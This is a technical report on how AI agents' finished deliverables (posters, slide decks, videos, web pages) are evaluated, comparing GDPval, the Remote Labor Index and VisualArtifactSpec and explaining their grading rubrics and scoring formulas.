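# Evaluating AI Agents on Documents, Designs, Videos and Web Pages

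## What a deliverable is and why it has no answer key

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a slide editor. People increasingly give agents jobs that end in finished work, such as a slide deck, a conference poster, a short animation or a web page that takes bookings. In this report, a *deliverable* is a finished file or set of files that a client or reader could use as it stands. Evaluating deliverables means judging how good they are, consistently enough to compare one agent with another. This is harder than marking an exam or testing a program, because nobody can write down in advance what the right poster looks like.

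The instructions an agent receives are its *brief*. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 211 briefs for presentations, static graphics, animations and videos, and web interfaces. Each contains objectives, source materials, constraints and a list of what to hand in. A set of such tasks with a fixed scoring procedure is a *benchmark*. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) introduces a smaller benchmark of 30 tasks. Agents must produce PDF, PowerPoint, Word, web, video and image files, formats in which layout and looks count as well as content.

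An agent consists of a model and a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function that takes in context, such as text or images, and returns an output. The *harness* is the software around the model, which gives it tools and files, stores intermediate results, handles failed steps and ends the run. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) says that the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result in a loop, and that the harness is everything around that loop. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness matters for visual work because it determines whether the model can see what it has made. A model that can look at an image of its own poster may notice that the text runs off the page.

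### Stored answers and hidden tests

Question-answering benchmarks compare each response with a stored answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark made of questions with "a single, indisputable answer". *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned it up and cut it to 1,000 questions. One question is when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (June 24, 1896). Another is the longitude of Lilongwe, for which the stored answer is 33.7738 and anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is accepted. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of two fractions, correct answers out of all questions and correct answers out of those attempted. If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines the other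 200, the fractions are 0.60 and 0.75, and the score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

A coding benchmark can score an agent's work by running the program. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses 202 real issues, meaning reported problems and requests, from public software projects in 13 programming languages. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The scoring software then applies the agent's changes in a clean environment, discards any edits to the test files and runs tests that were not part of the task. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent resolved the issue. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent broke something else. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes. The best configuration,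 which used Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 81.5% of attempts.

The tests never compare the agent's code with the developers' own. Two different programs can both pass, although faulty tests sometimes fail a valid solution. So variety in the output is only part of the problem with posters. They also lack what code usually has, a description of correct behaviour that experts can turn into equivalent tests. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives task designers a rough rule that if two experts each wrote a checking program from the task description, any solution that passed one should pass the other. It advises rejecting tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) likewise barred open-ended questions from its set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

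That advice is sensible for exams and code, but applied strictly it would exclude nearly every poster brief. If two designers each wrote a program to check the same poster, both programs would test the page size and the spelling of the venue, but they would otherwise have little in common.

### What breaks with a poster or a video

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems and 29 benchmarks, uses "artifact" for what this report calls a deliverable. It defines a *creative artifact* as one whose content, form, behaviour or arrangement "permits multiple goal-satisfying realizations". A single stored answer can't represent all of them. If posters are scored by their likeness to one professional's poster, a good poster with a different layout loses marks for being different. A poster with the wrong date is still wrong, however open the brief, because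 it doesn't satisfy the goal. Open-ended work still has criteria, though Wang and colleagues argue that these are incomplete, mixed in kind and liable to change.

The requirements also conflict with each other. A scientific poster must be faithful to its source, select the right content, guide the eye, stay legible and fit on one page, and Wang and colleagues note that improving one of these can undo another. Adding a missing result can make the text overflow, and shrinking the text to fit can make it unreadable from a normal distance. A code change can also fix one thing and break another, which is why coding benchmarks rerun the tests that already passed. But a program can satisfy all its tests at once, while a designer with too much material has to decide what to give up, and several choices may be defensible.

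Some faults do not show up in the file. A program can read every text box in a slide deck and still miss text spilling out of its box, one shape covering another or letters too pale for their background. *EditPPT* (2026) describes these as defects that appear only on *rendering*, when software turns the file into the picture a viewer sees. *From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control* (2026), a study of poster generation, therefore counts overflow, missing figures, illegible figures and broken reading order on the final rendered posters.

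Checking one rendering may not be enough, either. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) found that most AI-generated web pages had compatibility problems in at least one viewing environment. Of the incompatible cases, 88.3% had failures affecting the whole page, such as content cut off because the page did not adapt to the device's width. Some faults can't be found just by looking. *WebCompass* (2026) includes among its defects a control that ignores clicks, which can look perfect in a screenshot. In a video, the picture and the narration may each be fine alone but out of sync when played together.

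Taste is hard to grade because even professionals disagree about it. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) asked working designers and other creative professionals to judge AI-generated ads, brand images, videos, web pages and app designs. The raters agreed fairly well about illegible text and broken visual hierarchy, but much less about visual appeal. One rater called an ad image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). For landing pages, W fell from 0.484 at the ideas stage to 0.293 at the mock-up stage, then rose slightly to 0.333 at the final stage, by which point every model was producing a functionally acceptable page.

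That drop may not be purely a matter of taste. Only five raters judged each kind of work, and rankings are less stable when the things being ranked are close in quality. The raters' written comments do support the taste explanation, since raters increasingly justified their choices by personal preference. But the figure for ad images rose from 0.345 to 0.549 as attention moved to typography, contrast and other features people can point to. How much taste matters seems to depend on the kind of work and how far along it is.

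### What to evaluate, and with what evidence

"Is it good?" combines too many questions. Wang and colleagues separate them by first asking what is being evaluated. The obvious target is the deliverable, judged by whether it meets the stated requirements and serves its intended use. An evaluator may instead look at the process that made it, including how soon the agent noticed a fault and whether the repair damaged work that was already sound. In Mr. Dre, a benchmark of report revision, content coverage or citation quality that had been satisfactory got worse by 16–27% during later revisions.

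The remaining target of evaluation is the system itself, over repeated runs or under changed conditions. An average score doesn't show how consistently a system succeeds on the same task. In coding tests by Dobrovolskii and colleagues, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 81.5% of attempts but solved only 73.8% of the tasks on all three tries. That inconsistency will matter to a company that wants to produce a thousand posters, though it may not matter to a client who needs one.

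Whatever the target, a judgment needs something to look at and someone or something to do the judging. The survey's name for the first is an *evidence channel*, and for the second an *evaluator*. Together they make an *evaluation signal*. There are four types of evaluator:

- A *rule* applies an explicit condition that a computer can execute, such as a software test or a limit on page count.
- A *specialist model* does one narrow job, such as reading the text in an image or detecting objects.
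- A *model judge* is a language or multimodal model that interprets the criteria for the case in front of it.
- A *person* may be an expert, the client, an intended user or a paid crowd worker.

This is not a ranking from weak evidence to strong. A rule is better than a designer at finding one wrong digit in a phone number, but useless for deciding whether a photograph is dull. Adding evaluators doesn't always add much information either, because several model judges may share a blind spot, possibly with the model that made the poster.

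### A museum's poster and booking page

Take an invented case. A small maritime museum wants a one-page A3 poster and a booking page for an exhibition about shipwrecks, both made from the same fact sheet. The exhibition runs from 14 March to 29 August 2027 and closes on Mondays. Adults pay €12 and children under 12 enter free. Guided tours take 25 people, and wheelchair users come in through the north entrance. The sponsor's logo must appear on the poster. The survey's six evidence channels would look like this:

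| Evidence channel | In the museum's case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | The brief and the fact sheet | Mistakes in the fact sheet itself |
| Structured state | Text boxes and images in the poster's editable file; the code of the booking page | Whether the result reads well or looks right |
| Rendered output | The printed poster; the page on a laptop and a phone | The cause of a visible fault |
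| Runtime behaviour | A trial booking, from choosing a date to saving the reservation | Any route through the page that nobody tried |
| Construction history | The record of the agent's edits, checks and repairs | Steps missing from the record |
| Use outcomes | Completed bookings, abandoned forms, visitors at the door | Why people behaved as they did |

Fixed rules can check much of a deliverable. A script can confirm that the poster is a single A3 page, that its dates and prices match the fact sheet, that the file includes the sponsor's logo and that no text box crosses the edge. It can also check that the booking page exists. Web tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) require the agent to leave a runnable file in a specified place, and a well-written answer without that file fails. On the booking page, the script can order tickets for two adults and a nine-year-old and check that the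 total is €24. It can also try to book a Monday, or the 26th place on a tour, and check that the page refuses the booking. It should then check the database, because the page might show a success message without saving the booking. Anthropic similarly defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether the reservation exists, not whether the agent reports having made it.

The poster could pass all these checks and still be bad. Someone has to see whether people can read the dates from across a corridor, whether the eye goes to the exhibition's title or to the sponsor's logo, and whether the poster and the booking page seem to belong to the same event. Software can help with parts of this. For example, a text-recognition model could try to read the dates from a photograph of the printed poster, and a model judge could comment on the layout. But suppose one design fills the page with a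 wreck and has room for only the title, dates and web address, while another includes the tour times and directions to the north entrance. The museum's curator and its marketing manager could reasonably disagree about which is better, and no fact on the sheet would settle it.

Neither of them can tell by looking whether the work will succeed with the public. Visitors' actions would show this. They might turn up on a Monday, give up at the date picker, ring the museum to ask a price that is printed on the poster, or wait at the wrong door in a wheelchair. This evidence is the closest to what the museum wants, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and hard to interpret. If bookings rise in July, the cause may be the poster or the school holidays. None of the 18 evaluation protocols that Wang and colleagues compare uses such evidence, so the judgment is usually left to the person or software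 that looks at the finished work.

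## Judging an agent's work against a professional's

Graders need a standard for deciding whether a finished poster is good enough. Benchmark designers can provide one by having a professional carry out the same brief and showing graders both results. The professional's output is the *reference deliverable*. Graders use it to see how much finish the job called for and what a paying client would have received. They don't score the agent's work by how closely it resembles the reference. In the museum's case, a local designer might have made the exhibition poster for €400. A second designer may dislike both layouts and still judge whether the agent's version would serve the museum as well.

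This standard depends on the quality of the professionals' work. Decent work from an agent looks strong next to a rushed reference and poor next to a brilliant one. The choice of jobs matters at least as much. In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks that compare agents with professionals, about a month apart. The best agent matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons on one benchmark and in 2.5% of projects on the other.

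### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. To choose its tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, health care and finance. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations that paid the most in total wages and consisted mainly of computer work. They used a language model to label every task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight on frequent or important tasks. Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44.

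The occupations range from lawyers and registered nurses to concierges and private detectives. They include producers, editors, and audio and video technicians, but not graphic designers or animators.

OpenAI then recruited people who had worked in these occupations for at least four years. They averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than one applicant in ten was accepted. Each expert wrote requests based on real work, attached any files needed and supplied a finished deliverable. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes some of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote in Excel. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a PDF report on an insurance claim.

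The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Models screened each task for obvious problems, such as a missing file or a job that looked too short. People then reviewed it at least three times, and five times on average. A generalist checked it against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the job with the information supplied. Another reviewer kept sending the task back until it was good enough. Graders later rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. That is good for a benchmark, but it also means the agents seldom had to work out what the client wanted.

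OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and its main results come from this subset. Graders use *pairwise comparison*, which means judging which of two deliverables for the same task is better. An expert from the occupation receives the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. This takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

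The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content, which could still reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the agent's work to the professional's or rate them equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the original tests, at 47.6%. It did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout.

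If graders sometimes call a tie, an agent exactly as good as the professionals will have a win-or-tie rate above 50%. For example, if graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons, such an agent would win 40% and lose 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Opus 4.1 was still somewhat behind, since the professional won 52.4% of comparisons outright.

An agent's work can lose to a professional's and still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a label for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5 had done better. In the remaining cases, nearly half the sample, the agent's work was acceptable but the professional's was stronger.

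Scores have risen quickly since. By February 2026 the best was GPT-5.2 Pro at 74%, which Brand and Burnham break down into 60% wins and 14% ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave these win-or-tie rates:

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

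A score of 84.9% means graders preferred the professional's work in about one comparison in seven. The "Pro" versions, which OpenAI sells as stronger, scored slightly lower than the ordinary versions. Differences of a point or two at this level probably mean little.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that includes more recent models. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). These are Elo ratings, which place models relative to each other. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval-AA has a model compare the agents' outputs and leaves out the professionals' work, so its ratings can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals. Newer models don't always rank higher. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra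 about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

### The Remote Labor Index: jobs that freelancers had already done

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. To choose its tasks, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that require physical presence, a team or conversation with the client, and those whose results can't be judged right away, such as search-engine optimisation. Evaluators also had to be able to open each deliverable in a web-based viewer, which ruled out desktop apps. They dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects.

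This left a little over 40 categories. The team posted a job advertisement in each and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, including the brief, the input files and what they had delivered. The team added some work that it found online, with its creators' permission, and a few custom pieces.

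The team kept 240 of an initial 550 projects, in 23 categories. Video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest. Reviewers checked that each brief was complete and that a reasonable client would accept the freelancer's deliverable. In most cases a client had paid for it. They swapped real company names and logos for invented ones, but otherwise tried to keep the client's wording. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, because a few were very expensive. Ten projects are public. The rest are private so that developers can't train models on them.

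RLI evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. They read the brief, look through the input files and the reference, then open the agent's files and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is so much worse in quality that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
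3. It meets the conditions for verdict 2 and is better overall than the reference.

Three people evaluate each project independently and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that receive verdict 2 or 3.

The imaginary client is meant to keep personal taste out of the judgment. An evaluator who hates flat-colour animation still has to ask whether the person who ordered it would accept it. The training materials also tell evaluators to allow a "zone of acceptable error". If the freelancer's own work has a small flaw or lacks something minor, the agent's work may too. A critical flaw, however, ends the evaluation at once. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate list of criteria for each project, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

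The team rechecked every success. Because an automation rate near zero could simply reflect harsh evaluators, two authors also regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons, and they found no good work that evaluators had wrongly failed.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in the original tests was Manus, a commercial product, at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One video ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. In one set of architectural pictures, the house looked different from view to view.

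The few successes included logos, sound effects for a retro video game, an interactive data chart and a pair of Halloween-themed Facebook ads.

Scores on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard rose slowly at first, from 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.17% for Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says that evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

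The leaderboard gives no margin of error for these figures, but treating the projects as a random sample of such work gives a rough one. The 15.8% rate, about 38 projects out of 240, then has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%. The 2025 rate of 2.5% has an interval of about 1% to 5%. These ranges are well apart, so the improvement isn't luck. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects, which could be luck. The agents also had more time, bigger budgets and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so better models explain only part of the rise.

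### A tree-care advertisement and an engagement ring

One RLI project is a 60-second animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The agent receives only a recording of the voiceover. It has to produce a 2D animation in a flat graphic style that takes viewers through the company's process and makes them trust the company. In Mazeika and colleagues' summary of what is evidently the same brief, the animation must also have bold lettering, natural colours, subtle character animation and smooth transitions.

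An evaluator of this narrated animation project has to judge whether the pictures explain what the narrator is talking about and whether the characters move like people. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the project in 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety saw smoother animation that was better timed to the audio, but a client still wouldn't have accepted the film by Fable 5, the best agent, as finished.

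Another client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, a rectangle with trimmed corners, and wants the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is narrow and pointed at both ends. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts and looked good at first glance. On closer examination, the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because of its "low-effort rounded prong design" (prongs are the small claws that hold the stone). Comparing the ring with a professional's helps to expose this sort of fault, since an evaluator who knows little about jewellery can see how the professional shaped the prongs.

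The ring project also shows why evaluators need the *native file*, the editable form of a deliverable, as well as a picture of it. A jeweller can't make a ring from a picture. In an RLI project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive view of the room made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the view was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

### Why one benchmark gave 47.6% and the other 2.5%

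GDPval and RLI didn't test exactly the same agents, but that explains very little of the gap between their scores. Both tested GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues list its win rate on GDPval as 39.0%, while its automation rate on RLI was 1.7%. Newer models haven't closed the gap: GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI. The reason must lie in the jobs, the grading or the conditions under which the agents worked.

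| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote from their own experience | Past freelance projects, most of them paid for by clients |
| Selection | Five tasks for each of 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories, without the writing categories |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides, text | Video, 3D models, graphics, audio, floor plans |
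| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Mean human time | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for graders | Which deliverable is better? | Does this satisfy the brief as well as the reference, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Do graders know which is the professional's? | No, at least in principle | Yes |
| Best result at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |

(The GDPval times are for the 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also give an average of 7 hours elsewhere in the paper.)

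The data count against **task length** as the main reason for the difference in results between GDPval and RLI. RLI projects did take people more than twice as long at the median, and on GDPval agents did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the two sets overlap a good deal. A quarter of the public GDPval tasks took ten hours or more, and half of the RLI projects took less than 11.5 hours. If length were the main reason, agents should do far better on the short RLI projects than on the long ones, and the July 2026 results show that they don't.

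**The kind of work** is a more likely explanation. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, while RLI projects mostly end in something to look at or listen to. They partly link the low RLI scores to AI models' general weakness at multimedia tasks. The successes on RLI partly fit this explanation. The tasks agents could already do in 2025 included writing reports and code for data charts, which resemble GDPval work.

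However, agents also succeeded at logos and sound effects, so their successes weren't limited to text. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that many failures came in architecture, games and web development, where an agent has to inspect or operate what it has made and then fix it. An image generator can produce a logo in one step, but not a set of matching floor plans and room views. This description of the failures seems right to me, though it is an interpretation of evaluators' comments, not an experimental result.

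The selection of projects certainly lowered the RLI scores, because Mazeika and colleagues left out writing categories that AI could already handle, but it can't account for most of the gap. If they had added 30 writing projects and Manus had completed every one, its rate would have been 36 out of 270, or 13%. To reach 47.6%, Manus would have had to complete about 207 extra projects without a single failure, and adding that many would nearly double the size of the benchmark.

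**The question put to graders** may not explain much of the gap between RLI and GDPval scores either, and could even narrow it. A plain but sound animation can pass on RLI if it satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, but on GDPval it loses if the grader prefers the professional's version. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and experts rated about 29% of the losses they re-examined as unfit for use. If the re-examined losses are typical, fewer than 18% of its deliverables were unusable. Asking GDPval graders only whether the work was usable would therefore have raised GPT-5's score and widened the gap.

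In practice, RLI evaluators might still be stricter, because they know which work is the agent's and stop as soon as they find a critical flaw. Whether this lowers the scores is untested, since neither team had graders answer both questions about the same deliverables.

The working conditions probably lowered the agents' scores in 2025, when many of them had only an hour per project. Brand and Burnham suspected this too, but noted that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the RLI team extended the time limit and installed more software.

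The evidence suggests that the difference in results comes mainly from the kind of work and partly from how the projects were selected. A firmer answer would require running the same agents under the same conditions on both sets of jobs and asking all the graders the same question.

### Longer jobs are not always harder

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its *time horizon*, the longest task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They usually plot success against task length, fit a falling curve and read off the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The resulting figure, such as "two-hour tasks", is easy to understand and to compare across models from different years.

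The Center for AI Safety tried to estimate time horizons on RLI in July 2026, but the method didn't work. When it grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. If an agent completes, say, 15% of two-hour projects and 17% of forty-hour projects, its success rate never reaches 50% within that range, and extending the trend would suggest that it reaches 50% only on projects longer than forty hours, which is not a meaningful horizon.

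The reason may be that hours measure different things in different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham concluded from the public RLI projects that many take a long time because they involve a lot of fiddly details. A set of product animations for a pair of earbuds took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. The Center for AI Safety mentions digital art and coding as slow human work that current models can finish in minutes, while they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

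On GDPval, where most of the work is research and writing, success did fall as tasks got longer. Length may predict difficulty fairly well among similar jobs but poorly across a mixture of animation, jewellery and floor plans, which would fit both results. The RLI finding is limited, though, because freelancers reported their own hours, 16% of the projects have no recorded time, and even 38 successes are not many to divide among several groups. The analysis also pools all kinds of work, so a ten-minute animation could well be harder for an agent than a ten-second one without the figures showing it.

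## Meeting the brief and doing it well: rubrics and the dimensions of quality

Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index give each project one verdict, which covers both whether the agent did what the client asked and whether the work is good enough to accept. Other benchmarks score the two separately. A *requirement check* is a yes-or-no judgment of whether something the brief explicitly asked for is present and works. A *quality rating* is a graded judgment of how well the deliverable suits its audience, purpose and medium. A *rubric* is the written list of criteria for these judgments, often with weights.

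A deliverable can do perfectly on requirements and badly on quality, or the reverse. If the maritime museum's poster passes every requirement check but prints the dates in pale grey six-point type at the bottom of a crowded page, it deserves a low quality rating. A beautiful poster that wrongly gives the closing date as 29 July fails a requirement, and will keep visitors away for the exhibition's last month.

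Requirement checks and quality ratings can cover the same material. One task in VisualArtifactSpec 1.0 is to make a graphic for first-year students. The requirement checks cover whether the graphic includes the required samples and calculations, while a quality rating covers how clearly it explains averages, sample counts and the limits of observational data to those students.

### How 322 candidate tasks became 211

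Ouyang and colleagues, a team from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, released VisualArtifactSpec in November 2026. Its 211 tasks fall into four families:

- 47 presentations, mostly new slide decks, but also decks that must follow a template
- 72 static graphics, including posters, infographics, banners and sets of cards
- 32 animations and videos
- 60 web interfaces, from reading sites and data explorers to pages that must remember what the user has done

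The team began with 322 candidates. It collected public papers, reports, datasets, manuals and media, and checked that the files were usable and that an evaluator could observe the result. For some revision and repair tasks, it prepared the input itself, such as an animation with deliberate faults. It then wrote each brief and material that only evaluators see, including reference facts, requirement checks and descriptions of good and bad work.

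Next, agents attempted the tasks, and the team revised them where these trials exposed ambiguous instructions or missing resources. For the final 211, the team looked for a range of media, purposes and sources, and for results that evaluators could judge. Two tasks from the same source could both stay if they called for different work, such as making a deck and revising one, but not if they differed only superficially.

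### Acceptance groups, where every item must pass

The requirement checks cover facts, file formats, editability and limits on what the agent may change. For web interfaces they also cover whether the required operations work. Ouyang and colleagues sort the checks into *acceptance groups*, each with one objective, such as crediting sources or keeping the file editable. A group passes only if every item in it passes. The groups share 50 points equally:

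base = 50 × (groups passed ÷ total number of groups)

With ten groups, each is worth five points, so one failed group lowers the base from 50 to 45. The deduction is the same whether the agent failed one item in the group or all of them.

This all-or-nothing rule makes sense when the items are useless separately. On the museum's booking page, one group might include choosing a date, showing the right price and saving the reservation. A page that does the first two but loses the reservation is useless. The rule is harsher on a group of loosely related facts, where one typing error loses as many points as leaving out every fact. A failed group loses ten points in a task with five groups but only 2.5 in a task with 20. Ouyang and colleagues fix the groups before they compare agents, which stops them from adjusting the groups to suit a result, but someone still has to decide which items belong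 to each objective.

A reading website made by the model Kimi K3 failed on requirements but was not badly made. Its base score was 30.77, the score a site would get for failing five of 13 groups. Clicking an article's title in the search results took the reader to an old saved position, with the title out of sight above the screen. In another test, the evaluator made storage fail, restored it and then added a bookmark. The site displayed a confirmation, but the bookmark was gone after a reload. The site still gained 4.65 points for quality, slightly better than ordinary.

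### Eighteen criteria for quality

Ouyang and colleagues divide quality into four dimensions with 18 criteria. The weights add up to 100.

| Dimension | Criterion | What the judge looks at | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Conceptual expression | Whether ideas and terms are accurate and clear to this audience | 9 |
| | Support for claims | How well evidence and data back up what the work claims | 9 |
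| | Content selection | Relevance, priorities, density and tone | 7 |
| Organization | Overall structure | The path of the whole explanation or argument | 6 |
| | Local organization | Order and relationships within a page or comparison | 5 |
| | Continuity and closure | Links between pages or states, and a proper ending | 4 |
| Visuals | Visual hierarchy | Where the eye starts and what stands out | 5 |
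| | Composition and layout | Space, balance, grids and margins | 8 |
| | Typography and legibility | Text size, contrast and spacing at the real viewing size | 7 |
| | Visual encoding | Whether marks and colours reliably match their meanings | 5 |
| | Contextual aesthetics | Whether the style fits the occasion | 7 |
| | Graphical craftsmanship | Outlines, line widths, crops, proportions and alignment | 6 |
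| | Visual consistency | Stable styles and identities across pages and formats | 3 |
| | Scanning and temporal rhythm | Eye movement, pacing and transitions | 3 |
| | Colour relationships | How well the colours go together | 6 |
| Delivery | Direct usability | Whether the user can find, open and use the files | 4 |
| | Editable structure | Whether the native files are editable and well organised | 3 |
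| | Traceability and handoff | Whether someone can verify sources, calculations and changes | 3 |

The criteria have separate scopes so that the judge doesn't penalise one fault several times. Pale text on a pale background belongs under typography, a colour that means two different things under encoding, and colours that merely clash under colour relationships.

A model judge rates each criterion from −3 to +3. Written *rating anchors* describe what the numbers mean:

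- −3: severe failure
- −2: sustained damage to major content or processes
- −1: a real but local defect
- 0: complete and satisfactory, but ordinary
- +1: excellent, with visible room for improvement
- +2: fully refined, with no improvement left that would make a material difference
- +3: as good as +2, with a non-obvious design that solves a real problem in the task and brings substantial benefits over a polished conventional solution

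The judge must cite a page, region, timestamp or state of the web page to support each rating. To give +1, it must also name the remaining limitation. To give +2, it must review everything the criterion covers and search for weaknesses.

Each task has its own version of the anchors. For scanning and rhythm in a deck of eight projected research slides, the judge considers whether the eye moves over each slide in a sensible order and stops at the key conclusions. For five cards on a phone, the judge considers where readers start on each card, how dense it is and how fast they can get through it. A layout that suits a lecture room could therefore get a lower rating on a phone, even though the criteria are the same.

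### From ratings to a total score

The scoring software converts ratings to points before it averages them. A rating of 0 gives 0 points, +1 gives 10, +2 gives 25 and +3 gives 50. Negative ratings take points away, with a deduction of 50 for −3. The rest is weighted averaging:

dimension score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

quality adjustment = 0.25 × Content + 0.15 × Organization + 0.50 × Visuals + 0.10 × Delivery

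total = base + quality adjustment

Because the 18 weights add up to 100, each criterion changes the total by its weight times its points, divided by 100. Layout has a weight of 8 and a +2 rating is worth 25 points, so a poster rated +2 for layout gains 8 × 25 / 100 = 2 points on the total. A +3 rating would add 4.

The steps between ratings get bigger towards the top, so outstanding work on one criterion counts for more than good work on two. With equal weights, ratings of 0 and +2 average 12.5 points, while two ratings of +1 average 10.

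Totals range from −50 to 100. Work that meets every requirement in an ordinary way gets 50. From there, +1 on all 18 criteria raises the total to 60, +2 to 75, and +3 to 100. The outputs that passed every requirement check gained at most 25 points for quality, so none of them scored above 75. A score of 70 is therefore a better result than it would be as a school mark.

### A research deck and a set of hurricane cards

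In one task, the agent has to make an eight-slide presentation about ResNet, an image-recognition network, for a research-group meeting. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both met every requirement, so each had a base score of 50. Sol's quality adjustment was 23.20 and DeepSeek's was 13.65, for totals of 73.20 and 63.65.

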